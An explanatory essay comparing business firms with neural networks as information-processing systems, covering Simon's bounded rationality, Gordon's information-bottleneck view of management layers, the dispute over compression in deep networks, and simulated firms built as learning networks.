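# Corporations and Neural Networks as Information-Processing Systems

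## What is being compared, and what would make the likeness meaningful?

A business firm and an artificial neural network both take in more information than any one of their parts can handle, condense it, and use the result to act or produce outputs. Management theorists have compared firms with brains since the 1970s, and around 2000 some economists began to model the firm as a neural network. Other writers think the firm is closer to an operating system, which allocates a computer's resources by explicit rules, or to a guidance system, which steers towards a target by measuring how far off it is. The choice of comparison affects how we expect a firm to correct its mistakes, where we look for its knowledge, and whether we think it can have goals that none of its members chose.

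### Neural networks

An artificial neural network, or network for short, is a mathematical function that consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before, multiplies each of them by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. Suppose a unit receives the numbers 2 and 3, has weights of 0.5 and −1, and follows a rule that turns negative sums into zero. Its sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so it passes on 0. If the second weight rises to 0.2, the sum becomes 1.6 and the unit passes that on instead. A network with *k* layers is a chain of such steps,

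f(x) = f_k(f_{k−1}(… f_1(x))),

where x is the input and each f_i is the calculation that one layer performs.

The weights start as random numbers, so the first outputs are useless. During training, software feeds the network examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, so its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the piece that came next. A method called backpropagation works back from the output to compute how much each weight contributed to the loss. Another program, the optimiser, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that should lower the loss, and the cycle repeats over a very large number of examples. According to a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that treats AI as a social technology comparable to markets and bureaucracies, this procedure sacrifices performance in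 rare situations to achieve good average performance. The largest language models also cost so much to train that their developers update them only at long intervals.

People use the word "network" loosely for three different things. A network in training is part of a larger system that includes the data, the loss, the optimiser and the engineers who chose them, and its weights change at every step. A trained network in use turns inputs into outputs, usually with fixed weights. If it is a language model, its output depends on the text in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time, but that output does not change its weights. An AI agent is a trained network combined with software that lets it act in steps, use tools and see the results. It can correct a mistake without any change to its weights, for example by running a program, receiving an error message and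 trying a different command.

A statement about firms and networks can be true of one of these and false of the others. "Networks learn from their errors" describes training, but not a trained language model answering questions. It describes an agent only in the sense that a person learns by keeping notes on errors. Claims about goals need the same care. The Knight essay points out that language models are not themselves optimisers, even though optimisers adjust their parameters during training. A claim that firms and networks both pursue an objective should therefore specify whether the network's objective is the training loss, some tendency of the trained network, or the task a user gave an agent. Firms don't separate training from use in this way, since their staff keep learning while they work.

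### Firms

A firm is a whole business organisation, including its people, procedures, records and software. Authority connects the people, and Simon (1978), in his economics Nobel lecture *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, explained why so much work is done under it. An employer who hires a secretary does not yet know which letters will need typing, and the secretary has no great preference among them. Under an employment contract, the secretary accepts instructions within some range, so the employer can wait to choose the letters until they know which are needed. A contract for specified services would not give the employer this flexibility.

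Simon's larger subject was bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions with limited knowledge and limited ability to calculate. Classical economic theory assumed that decision-makers know every alternative, can compute the consequences of each, are certain how to value those consequences, and can compare them all on one scale. Nobody in a real firm meets these conditions, so people simplify. They *satisfice*, which means they search until they find an option that meets their current level of aspiration, then stop. They replace remote goals with subgoals whose achievement they can observe and measure. They also divide decisions among specialists, whom they coordinate through communication and authority. Simon concluded that large organisations make sense only as "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities" to understand and calculate.

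The idea came from a puzzle Simon met in Milwaukee in 1934–5, where the school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds jointly. The heads of the two agencies agreed on the programme's aims but quarrelled over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. The method in economics textbooks was to balance the marginal returns on the two, but nobody could measure either. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place for children to play with adult guidance. Simon and DeWitt Dearborn later found the same pattern among businessmen who had read the same case study. Sales and accounting executives identified a sales problem, while manufacturing executives identified a problem of internal organisation.

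Some economists doubted that the internal workings of a firm mattered. Milton Friedman held that the test of a theory is whether it predicts well enough for its purpose, however unrealistic its assumptions. On that view, an economist may treat the firm as a single profit-maximiser, which leaves nothing inside it to compare with a network's layers. Simon replied that researchers can observe decisions directly, and that the aggregate data usually offered as evidence of maximising fit bounded rationality just as well. Downward-sloping demand curves, for example, follow from many decision rules, including irrational ones, as the economist Gary Becker had argued. Simon also admitted that field studies of decision-making in firms were costly and few. For the comparison with networks to be meaningful, Simon must be right at least that the way a firm reaches a decision affects what it decides.

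In Simon's later work, the scarce resource is attention. He wrote in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). In a further passage, quoted in Little's *Information and Attention* (2025), Simon treats a computer and a new organisational unit as two versions of the same remedy, which relieves the rest of the organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out.

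### From brains to neural networks

That passage is an early example of a writer putting a department and a machine in the same category. The machines Simon had in mind were orderly systems of symbols, rules and heuristics, whereas present-day networks are statistical models trained on large amounts of data. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which builds on Simon, stresses this difference. Simon's work supports a likeness between firms and information processors in general, but gives little support to a likeness between firms and neural networks.

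Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, used the vocabulary of neurophysiology in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) to present his viable system model, a scheme of what any organisation needs in order to survive. In *Viable System Model*, he recalled that readers had found an earlier mathematical version too hard, and that some commentators then called the new one an analogy, which he denied. Gareth Morgan's *Images of Organization* (1986) was openly a book of metaphors, including the organisation as machine, organism, culture and political system. Its chapter on the brain drew on research into information processing, organisational learning and cybernetics, the study of self-correcting systems. Morgan also compared organisations to holograms, in which any fragment can reproduce the whole picture.

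In *On organizations as brains*, Andersen (1992) objected that Morgan had looked at the brain only from the outside. To describe the inside, Andersen turned to newer cognitive science, including connectionism, the theory that mental processing takes place in large networks of simple processors. One of Andersen's examples is a small Norwegian shipping company that lost half its employees in a plane crash and, after the first shock, worked much as before. Animals can likewise lose large parts of the brain without losing much function. The outcomes are alike, but the company's remaining employees pooled what they knew and created new structures to do the missing work. The example is not evidence that brain tissue recovers in the same way.

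The comparison then became mathematical. *Information Processing and Organizational Structure* (DeCanio and Watkins, 1998) replaced the profit-maximising firm with a network of information-processing agents. *A computational theory of the firm* (Barr and Saraceno, 2002) represented the firm as a type of artificial neural network. *The Information Bottleneck Principle in Corporate Hierarchies* (Gordon, 2022) applied a theory of compression in deep networks to layers of management. Gordon remarked that earlier authors had noted the likeness only sporadically.

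### How to judge an analogy

In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse developed much of the vocabulary that philosophers still use for analogies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains it by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of what the two share, such as mass. The negative analogy consists of known differences, such as colour, which only the balls have. The neutral analogy covers what nobody has yet checked, such as whether molecules and balls have the same cross section when they scatter. The neutral analogy is the most useful to researchers because it suggests what to look for next.

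Counting similarities is a poor way to measure an analogy's strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too. Hesse therefore required that, in the better-known system, the shared features be causally linked to the feature being inferred. She also required that no known difference between the systems involve anything essential. Physicists once made good use of an analogy between heat and a flowing fluid, but on Hesse's account it became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

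Those conditions may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and guessed that it would share a thirteenth, attraction to metal points. He had no causal theory connecting this property to the other twelve.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that an analogy carries over relations between objects and leaves out most of the objects' own attributes. A battery is like a reservoir because both store potential energy and release it to provide power, whatever their shapes. When people liken an atom to the solar system, they carry over "more massive than" but not "hotter than", because mass belongs to a connected system with attraction, distance and orbit, and temperature does not. Gentner called this preference for connected relations systematicity. A match of surface features alone is a "mere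 appearance" match and explains little. An organisation chart and a network diagram both show tiers joined by lines, but that is a mere appearance match until someone works out what passes along the lines and what it does at the other end.

Systematicity can mislead too, as the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support simple life. Present-day Mars is colder, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold hinders life, so the inference is better for ancient Mars even though the match is worse. Judging an analogy therefore requires knowing how each relation affects the conclusion.

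### Three tests

Hesse's and Gentner's work yields three tests for any proposed likeness between a firm and a network.

- **Relations.** Do the parts of the firm stand in the same relations to one another as the parts of the network? If managers correspond to later layers, then what managers do with their subordinates' reports should correspond to what a later layer does with an earlier layer's outputs.
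- **Mechanism.** Does the same kind of process produce the result in both? The Norwegian shipping company and the injured brain share a result, which leaves this question open.
- **Prediction.** Does a fact about one system lead to a new fact about the other? In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds chemically similar to morphine and noticed that one of them made mice curl their tails into an S, as morphine did. Schaumann guessed that the compound might also relieve pain, and it did.

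A comparison can yield good predictions even when the two systems work by different mechanisms. Voltage and current in a wire obey an equation of the same form as pressure and flow in a pipe, so a measurement on one can predict a value in the other, although electrons and water move for different reasons. The same might be true of firms and networks. A comparison that predicts well at first can also fail in later cases. Niels Bohr's model of the atom did well with hydrogen but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, broke down for atoms with more than one electron. Even a failed comparison can be useful, because lining up two systems makes the differences between corresponding parts stand out, as Gentner (2025) reports in *Analogy*. For example, comparing a firm's budget dispute with a network's training shows that the network has a single loss, while the Milwaukee administrators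 had no common measure.

The most familiar version of the comparison, that firms and networks "both process information", passes none of the tests. A thermostat also processes information. It even meets the four conditions for self-regulation that *organization as brain* (Bolden, Cohen, Greenfield and colleagues, 2020) reproduces from Morgan. A system must sense its environment, relate what it senses to its operating norms, detect significant deviations and start corrective action. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target temperature, detects the gap and switches on the heating. Calling all three systems information processors attributes a property to each without describing how its parts are related. It identifies no mechanism, since a bending metal strip, a series of multiplications and a meeting of executives all qualify. And it supports no prediction about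 firms that would not apply equally to thermostats.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes a narrower claim, that markets, bureaucracies and AI models all produce coarse-grainings, which are simplified summaries that keep some features of a complex situation and discard the rest. This is still very broad, because macaques and thermostats do something similar. Macaques exchange signals of submission that give the troop a rough record of who would beat whom in a fight, and a thermostat reduces the motion of all the molecules in a room to one number, the temperature.

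The idea becomes informative when someone specifies what a summary leaves out and with what consequences. In nineteenth-century Chicago, the grain trade adopted broad grades so that buyers would not have to inspect every load. Elevator owners bought grain from farmers and blended good with mediocre until the mixture just qualified for the more lucrative grade. They profited because the grades did not record differences in quality within each band. Comparing firms and networks at this level of detail would require finding out what a layer of managers drops from the reports it receives, what a layer of units drops from its inputs, and whether the two lose information for similar reasons.

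## Do management layers compress information as network layers do?

Gordon used information theory, the mathematics of communication, to study this question. Economists such as Roy Radner had already modelled hierarchies of information processors, but Gordon focused on what each level keeps and drops. Gordon started from a general limit on chains of messages, derived a formula for what a manager should pass on, and ended with a remedy that deep networks also use.

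### Gordon's argument

The entropy of a quantity X measures how uncertain it is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A yes-or-no fact with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. If Y settles the yes-or-no fact completely, the mutual information is 1 bit. If Y has nothing to do with it, the mutual information is 0.

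Suppose information enters a firm at its lowest layer, L₁, and each layer sees only what the layer below sends up. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then says that

I(L₁;L₂) ≥ I(L₁;L₃) ≥ … ≥ I(L₁;L_N).

Top managers, however clever, cannot recover from the reports anything that a lower layer left out. This limit, known as the data processing inequality, also applies to a network whose layers each receive only the previous layer's output.

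Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of having a dangerous fault. News of its condition passes up through three managers, each of whom randomly misreports what they heard 10% of the time. The second manager's report is wrong when exactly one of the first two managers misreports, which happens 18% of the time.

| Report | Chance that it is wrong | Information about the fault |
|---|---|---|
| First manager's | 10% | 0.53 bits |
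| Second manager's | 18% | 0.32 bits |
| Third manager's | 24.4% | 0.20 bits |

The last report is still right about three times in four, yet it carries only a fifth of the original bit.

The inequality sets a ceiling and does not say what a layer ought to drop. For that Gordon turned to the information bottleneck, a principle that Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, had applied to deep networks. Let X be the input, Y the thing to predict, and X̂ a summary of X. The best summary makes this quantity as small as possible:

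I(X;X̂) − β I(Y;X̂).

The first term raises the score for everything the summary retains about the input. The second lowers it for whatever helps to predict Y, with β setting by how much, and the lowest score is best. Suppose a supervisor knows two unrelated yes-or-no facts, whether a machine is faulty and whether the canteen has run out of soup, and only the first affects whether production will stop. With β = 2, reporting both facts scores 2 − 2 = 0, reporting only the machine's condition scores 1 − 2 = −1, and silence scores 0, so the supervisor should report only the machine's condition. With β = 0.5, the scores are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so it is better to say nothing.

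In a firm, Gordon argued, the limit comes from managers' attention. Each level should send up the most relevant information that the next level has the capacity to absorb. In the formula, layer k−1 minimises

I(L_{k−2};L_{k−1}) − α_k I(L_{k−1};L_k),

where α_k stands for the attention of the decision-maker at level k. Further down, where several people read the same output, the sum of their attention replaces α_k. Each layer thus decodes what it received and encodes a shorter version. Gordon added that the layers need feedback from above to stay aligned, and put performance reviews and similar controls in the place of backpropagation.

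In real firms, information can also bypass management layers. Staff attach the full report to the executive summary, and a junior analyst may sit in while a superior presents the analyst's work. Gordon likened these practices to skip connections, which carry the output of an early layer of a network past one or more later layers. In the example of the faulty machine, giving the top manager the first manager's version as well as the third's raises the information from 0.20 bits to 0.53. Because the first manager's version already contains errors, exceeding 0.53 bits requires another observation of the machine. If a second observer also errs 10% of the time, independently of the first, the two reports together carry about 0.74 bits. According to Gordon, side channels correct errors by combining several filtered sources, but this benefit depends on how independent the sources are.

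Attaching a report to its summary resembles some skip connections more than others. Some networks place an early layer's output alongside a later one's, much as the report accompanies the summary. Others add the two outputs together, so the next layer receives a single combined signal. Engineers also adopted skip connections because error signals faded as they passed back through very deep networks during training, a problem that attaching a report to a summary does not address.

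### Problems with the mapping

The data-processing inequality adds little to the comparison because it holds for any chain in which each link receives information only from the one before, including a photocopy of a photocopy. It would hold even if nobody in the firm ever dropped anything relevant. Any substantial similarity has to come from the information bottleneck, the idea that layers lose information selectively.

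Selecting information requires a standard of relevance. When engineers train a network to recognise handwritten digits, the correct digit, Y, provides that standard. Gordon's formula for firms has no such outside quantity. It replaces Y with L_k, the next manager's version, so a layer scores well by sending whatever the next manager will take in, even memorable gossip with no bearing on the decision. Attention also appears in the formula as a weight, although Gordon's text describes it as an upper limit. A tighter limit does require more compression, but the paper gives no way to convert a manager's working hours into a value for α_k.

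One could repair the formula by setting Y to an outcome, such as next year's profit, but only if the organisation is pursuing a single outcome. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites Simon's account of the Work Projects Administration, an American relief agency of the 1930s, which had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. A field report condensed for one purpose would leave out facts needed for the other.

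People also filter reports for their own benefit. The same essay describes how China's leaders rewarded or sidelined provincial administrators according to figures such as growth in gross domestic product, and how their subordinates learned to manipulate the figures. Under Mao, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those statistics, and more than 30 million people starved. These examples concern states rather than firms, but reports pass up a chain in the same way. Unlike the random errors in the example of the faulty machine, these errors were all in the same direction. They resulted from self-interest, which a network's layers don't have, rather than from efficient compression.

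Gordon's treatment of loss is also awkward. To apply the bottleneck, the paper assumes that the transformations within each layer are invertible, meaning that one could fully recover the layer's input before it transmits anything. Yet it also describes managers who filter, misinterpret and summarise. These claims are compatible if all the loss happens during transmission, as when a department keeps every file but sends up one page. But Gordon's own examples of processing within a layer include statistical analysis and briefing notes, and individual sales figures can't be recovered from their average.

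### Do networks compress?

Gordon based the network side of the comparison on a theory that was already in dispute. Tishby and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv had reported in 2017 that training has two phases. In the first, the layers gain information about both the input and the correct output. In the second, which is longer, they lose information about the input while keeping what predicts the output. According to the theory, this compression explained why networks generalise, meaning that they do well on examples they have never seen.

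Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with the original code. A small network learned to sort 4,096 equally likely input patterns into two classes. Its units used the tanh rule, which squeezes any sum into the range from −1 to 1. To measure information, the researchers divided that range into 30 bins and treated all values within a bin as identical. They saw both phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, a common rule that turns negative sums into zero, the layers gained information about the input throughout training and the compression phase disappeared. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits, measured with a different method, showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU.

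The bins account for much of this. As training enlarges the weights, tanh outputs pile up near −1 and 1, so almost all of them fall in the two end bins and only about 1 bit of information seems to survive. A unit that computes an exact number without noise generally has infinite mutual information with a continuous input. To get a finite figure, researchers must sort its outputs into bins or assume noise that the network doesn't have, and their choice affects the result.

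Saxe and colleagues also found that compression and generalisation do not always occur together. Some tanh networks compressed and still did worse on new examples than on their training data, while simple linear networks generalised well without compressing. In another test, a network received 30 relevant inputs and 70 that were pure noise. Its information about the noise eventually fell while it was learning the relevant inputs, but its total information about the input still rose. This finding is the most favourable to Gordon, because the network discarded what its task did not need. It also shows that measuring only total information can fail to detect such selection.

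According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), a response to the critique declared, "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". That objection does not answer the results for linear networks, where Saxe's group could calculate the information exactly after assuming a level of noise. Other researchers then found compression in some networks with ReLU-like rules. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, reported that its extent varied with the activation rule and even the random starting weights, and that only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defends the theory by citing work in which ReLU networks compressed only when training penalised large weights. By contrast, a review cited in *Understanding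 and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023) concluded that the absence of compression was more likely to be the general rule.

The theory is still disputed, and *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) calls the evidence inconclusive and many of the earlier analyses unreliable. The best recent evidence for the theory comes from language models. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed the OLMo2 models through training. The versions with 7 billion and 32 billion adjustable numbers first gained information about the text to come and then slowly compressed their input, much as the theory predicted. The version with 1 billion completed the first phase, then wavered and drifted away from optimal compression. Across 47 models from several developers, those closer to optimal compression tended to score higher on a set of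 six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52.

This result revives the two-phase account for large models, but it supports a theory of management layers only indirectly. Conklin and colleagues averaged their measure over all of a model's layers and tracked it through training. They did not test whether a trained model loses information from one layer to the next, which would correspond to a report losing information as it moves up a hierarchy.

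There is evidence against the mapping on that step. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers, the design behind most current language models. It proves that, with random starting weights and ordinary training, two different prompts will almost surely never produce exactly the same internal numbers at the end of the prompt. Billions of comparisons on six models also found no two prompts that did. This guarantee can fail if engineers round the numbers coarsely. The paper also presents a program that recovers a text from the internal numbers at every position. The program tries possible first tokens (words or parts of words) until one reproduces the numbers at the first position, then keeps that token and moves on to the second.

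Both findings can be true, because a model can bring two prompts so close together that a coarse measure merges them while an exact one still tells them apart. Skip connections, which Gordon offered as a shared remedy, help preserve this detail. Transformers use the kind that adds a layer's input to its output, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that these connections tend to inhibit compression. They therefore make a transformer less like a series of bottlenecks.

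A manager's summary such as "Sales fell by 4%" is compatible with many combinations of results in individual shops, and no program could recover the right one from it. Gordon's assumption of invertible steps therefore fits a transformer better than it fits a department. Most of a language model's definite loss of information comes at the end, when it reduces its internal numbers to a single next word that many other prompts would also have produced.

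Mutual information also ignores the effort of reading. By this measure, a report in a language the executive cannot read contains as much information as its translation. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models: the internal numbers determine the input, but computing it efficiently is difficult. Since Simon's managers are short of attention, a theory of what they pass on would have to count the effort of extracting a fact as well as whether the fact is there.

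Gordon's paper contains no data from firms, and every measurement described above comes from networks. A test would need records of what front-line staff knew, what each level reported upwards, and what later happened. If managers work as bottlenecks, reports should lose information about the outcome more slowly than other information as they move up. If they lose both at the same rate, the hierarchy is losing information without favouring what bears on the outcome. The researcher would have to sort the reports into categories before measuring the information in them, and, as with Saxe's bins, the choice of categories could make compression appear where there is none or hide it where it exists.

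### Prices, statistics and language models as summaries

The comparison can also be made more broadly, without matching managers to layers. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that large models belong with markets, bureaucracies and democracies. Each produces a lossy summary, which they define as incomplete, selective and impossible to reverse. A price condenses many details about production into one number, so a buyer doesn't need to understand them. A language model condenses an enormous body of text into a form that people can put to new uses. This is consistent with the proof about prompts, because the model loses information from the text it learned from, while the proof concerns the text a user gives it.

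Two of the four, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, developed the idea in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They prefer the term coarse-graining, which comes from the study of complex systems. Shalizi's commentary on the *Science* article, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), explains how a language model acquires its coarse-graining. Most prompts are new to the model, so it must treat different-looking passages as similar and continue them in similar ways. In learning which passages to group together, it also learns which differences to ignore.

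A firm's accounting categories also compress information, and they can leave out something important. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks that reduced the financial economy to a few key variables before 2008. Those variables looked stable while instability built up in the housing market, to which the banks paid little attention.

Management layers and network layers compress information in loosely similar ways, but they handle unfamiliar cases differently. An official who meets a case that fits no category can use it to refine their understanding of the rule. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay, citing earlier research, reports that an algorithm in the same position applies the boundary it has already learned, perhaps with misplaced confidence. It is also harder to compensate for what a language model leaves out than for what an accounting manual leaves out, because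 the manual shows its categories, while in practice nobody can list which features of its input the model filters out.

Farrell and his co-authors also deny that large models are agents. On their account, people and other animals perceive a changing world, revise their models of it and devise new goals, whereas a language model estimates which words are likely to follow others. It has no conception of truth and falsity, and it depends on text and ratings that people have supplied. They suggest that we imagine an agent behind it for the same reason that we talk about states and markets as if they were characters in a story. Shalizi argues more bluntly that telling a model to "be an agent" only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of one, and that the model lacks even the kind of goal a thermostat has.

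The Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who observed that an executive's command loses some fidelity at each link in the chain of leadership. He predicted that thousands or millions of AI agents would carry out such commands in unison. Orders would then pass down the hierarchy without loss. Farrell and Shalizi answer that some of the loss is useful, because people lower down can adapt an order to local circumstances that those at the top do not know about.

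Others question the view of a language model as a passive summary. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, writes that the "agentic turn" has made critical accounts of language models harder to sustain, because developers now build systems to plan, write software and act across several programs. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) keeps the social comparison but places a "society of thought" inside each reasoning model. Timaite and Castelle are also sceptical of the industry's claims, but their objection is to the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual.

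The claim that these systems lack agency is most plausible for a trained language model that produces text on request. It is less plausible for an AI agent, which adjusts its next steps based on the results of earlier ones. The coarse-graining thesis does not depend on this claim. People also work from simplified pictures of the world, and they are agents, so a system can summarise information and still be an agent.

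### Managers are not simple units

In *Spacetimes with Semantics (III)*, a theoretical study of how systems represent knowledge, Burgess (2016) asked whether a management hierarchy could act as a trained neural network. Burgess drew the firm sideways, with the top of the company on the left. Customer demand enters through senior management and sales, passes through product managers and developers, and leaves as products, whose reception feeds back to the start. In Gordon's version, information enters at the operational level and climbs to the board. Burgess's choice of input layer suits the flow of orders and Gordon's suits the flow of reports, whereas the input layer in a neural network diagram is fixed.

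Burgess found the resemblance superficial. A unit in an artificial network is a simple device, while an employee is already a complex network with a large memory. Employees in the same layer also talk to one another and work in teams, which may help or hinder the firm's learning. A further problem is that a firm with a separate division for each concept has fixed its concepts in advance, and the divisions connect only through their shared superiors. A trained network can spread a concept such as "type of customer" over many units in several layers, without anyone having named it.

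People can behave like simple units if someone organizes them to. In January 1956 Simon and Allen Newell wanted to try out their Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems, before they had a computer to run it on. As Shalizi recounts from Simon's memoirs, they gave index cards to Simon's wife, three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one subroutine or recited one part of the memory when called upon. The group proved the theorems. It worked as a computer because its members did only what was on their cards, whereas employers usually hire people for what they can do without such detailed instructions.

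Burgess then sketched a more realistic company. Sales and support staff act as its senses and pass what they learn to developers and operations staff, neither of whom ranks above the other. Its members acquire basic skills slowly, through schooling and experience, and pick up operational knowledge quickly on the job. To remain stable, the company must deal with faults and complaints much faster than it could train new people to interpret them. Burgess concluded that a single point of control could not steer such a company and that a flatter one, with its staff closer to customers, would retain knowledge more reliably. Burgess argued this from the company's structure and gave no evidence from actual companies.

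## Can a firm be modelled as a neural network?

Burgess reasoned from a sketch of a company. Several economists have instead modelled firms with equations, so they can change a firm's size or surroundings and see the effect on its costs or profits. In one early model, managers process information but never learn. This model is a good baseline, because a pattern that appears without learning is weak evidence that firms learn as neural networks do.

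### Hierarchies that only calculate

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as information processors of limited capacity. They do simple operations, such as adding up sales figures, in parts and then combine the results. He judged an organizational structure by how many processors it needs and how much time passes between receiving information and acting on the decision.

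Van Zandt's *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (1994) illustrates how working in parallel saves time with the task of finding the largest of eight numbers: 3, 7, 8, 3, 9, 2, 3 and 1. One person comparing two numbers at a time needs seven steps. Four people working in parallel can do it in three steps. They reduce the list to 7, 8, 9 and 3 in the first step, two of them reduce it to 8 and 9 in the second, and one of them picks 9 in the third.

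That example assumes that everyone can see everyone else's results without extra work. In Radner's model, each manager has their own memory and needs an extra step to deal with each message, so sharing the work saves time but adds labour. The most efficient structures are lopsided hierarchies, in which a manager can have subordinates of different ranks.

A firm cannot eliminate delay in processing information by hiring more managers. According to *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1996), the time needed to add *n* numbers grows at least in proportion to log *n*. If people combine figures in pairs, adding a thousand figures takes at least ten rounds, and adding a million takes at least twenty.

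Delay matters because conditions change while a firm is calculating. In one of Van Zandt's models, a central office divides a resource among its shops. With 64 shops, the calculation takes 10 periods. If the firm groups the shops into eight divisions of eight, each division needs only 7 periods, so it divides its share using more recent data. But the central office's information is then 14 periods old, and total operations rise from 193 to 225. As long as managers have to be paid, the firm has an optimal size, which is smaller when conditions in the shops change faster.

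These models are also relevant to an old argument that large firms should never be less efficient than small ones, since a large firm can always copy several small ones. Van Zandt and Radner reply that units which behave exactly like independent firms have no headquarters coordinating them, so they hardly amount to one firm. They quote the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who wrote in 1934 that a coordinating decision must be compared with all the others and so must "pass through a single brain". Their own results were less decisive than Kaldor's argument, since larger scale could help or hurt depending on the statistical assumptions.

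Radner's hierarchy is a network only in the sense that its parts are connected. Its managers never change how they add sales figures, and every arrangement of managers produces the same total, so structure affects only speed and cost. In a neural network, the number and arrangement of the units also affect which functions it can compute.

### A simulated firm that learns

Barr and Saraceno put learning into the model. In *A computational theory of the firm*, the environment consists of ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 different situations. The facts feed into one hidden layer, meaning a layer between the input and the output, and the number of units in it, from 2 to 20, stands for the size of the firm. The network had 250 learning steps in which to improve its responses, and Barr and Saraceno repeated the exercise 300 times. They calculated profit as

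profit = revenue from accuracy − cost of delay − wages.

They distinguished two sources of inaccuracy. *Approximation error* arises when a network is too small to represent the correct rule, however long it trains. *Estimation error* arises when a network could represent the rule but has been trained on too little data to find the right weights. In classical learning theory, adding units reduces approximation error but increases estimation error, because the same data must determine more weights.

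Barr and Saraceno found that profit rose with firm size up to a point, then fell. Very small firms made too many mistakes, and very large ones cost more than their extra accuracy was worth. Profits were lower in complex environments and in unstable ones. The most profitable size fell as the environment became less stable, but only when the environment was complex.

Barr and Saraceno built their firm out of a neural network, so it was bound to behave like one, and the simulation can't show that real firms are networks. Its predictions about real firms would support the comparison only if they turned out to be correct and simpler models didn't make the same ones.

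By that standard, most of the findings are weak evidence. Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, while the wage bill grows with every unit, so almost any model with these features would produce a hump. Complex and unstable surroundings would also be expected to make it harder to decide well. Even the link between instability and smaller size doesn't require learning, since Van Zandt's shops produced it with fixed calculations. Van Zandt's later paper, *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, found the link again. Faster change favoured smaller hierarchies that delegated more of their decisions, and faster managerial processing had the opposite effect.

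The more distinctive prediction is that instability favours smaller firms *only* in complex environments, a condition absent from Van Zandt's result. A researcher could test this by comparing industries that change at different rates, separating those where decisions depend on few facts from those where they depend on many. If rapid change favoured small firms equally in both groups, delay would be enough to explain the effect, and the neural network model would add nothing to the explanation.

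Any model with a single best size for each environment must also account for the variety among real firms. Fioretti (2001) points out in *Knowledge and Structure* that firms in the same industry often have very different structures, and that some deliberately duplicate work. Toyota, for example, ran many alternative designs at once and kept its technical specifications loose for as long as possible. Researchers credited these habits with Toyota's speed in developing new models, although a firm that counted only processors and delay would regard the extra designs as waste.

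### IBM and the conglomerates

Barr and Saraceno illustrated their argument with IBM and the conglomerates of the 1960s. IBM was a very large firm that ran into trouble when the personal computer changed its industry. The conglomerates bought many unrelated businesses and so had more kinds of information to handle.

IBM noticed the change. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) describes an IBM group in Boca Raton that studied every PC on the market in the late 1970s. When companies began to buy PCs, the group's leader, Bill Lowe, persuaded IBM's central management committee to enter the business. IBM set up a separate division, which grew into a $4 billion business and would have been the third-largest computer company in the world on its own.

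Bresnahan and colleagues attribute the later trouble to assets the two businesses had to share, above all IBM's reputation with corporate customers. Mainframe buyers expected conservative, expensive machines that worked with their existing equipment, while the PC market rewarded open standards and quick experiments with other companies' parts. Managers of the two businesses fought over what IBM should stand for, and the PC division eventually lost its independence. The serious challenge to IBM's mainframes came roughly a decade after IBM decided to enter the PC market, mostly from makers of minicomputers and workstations.

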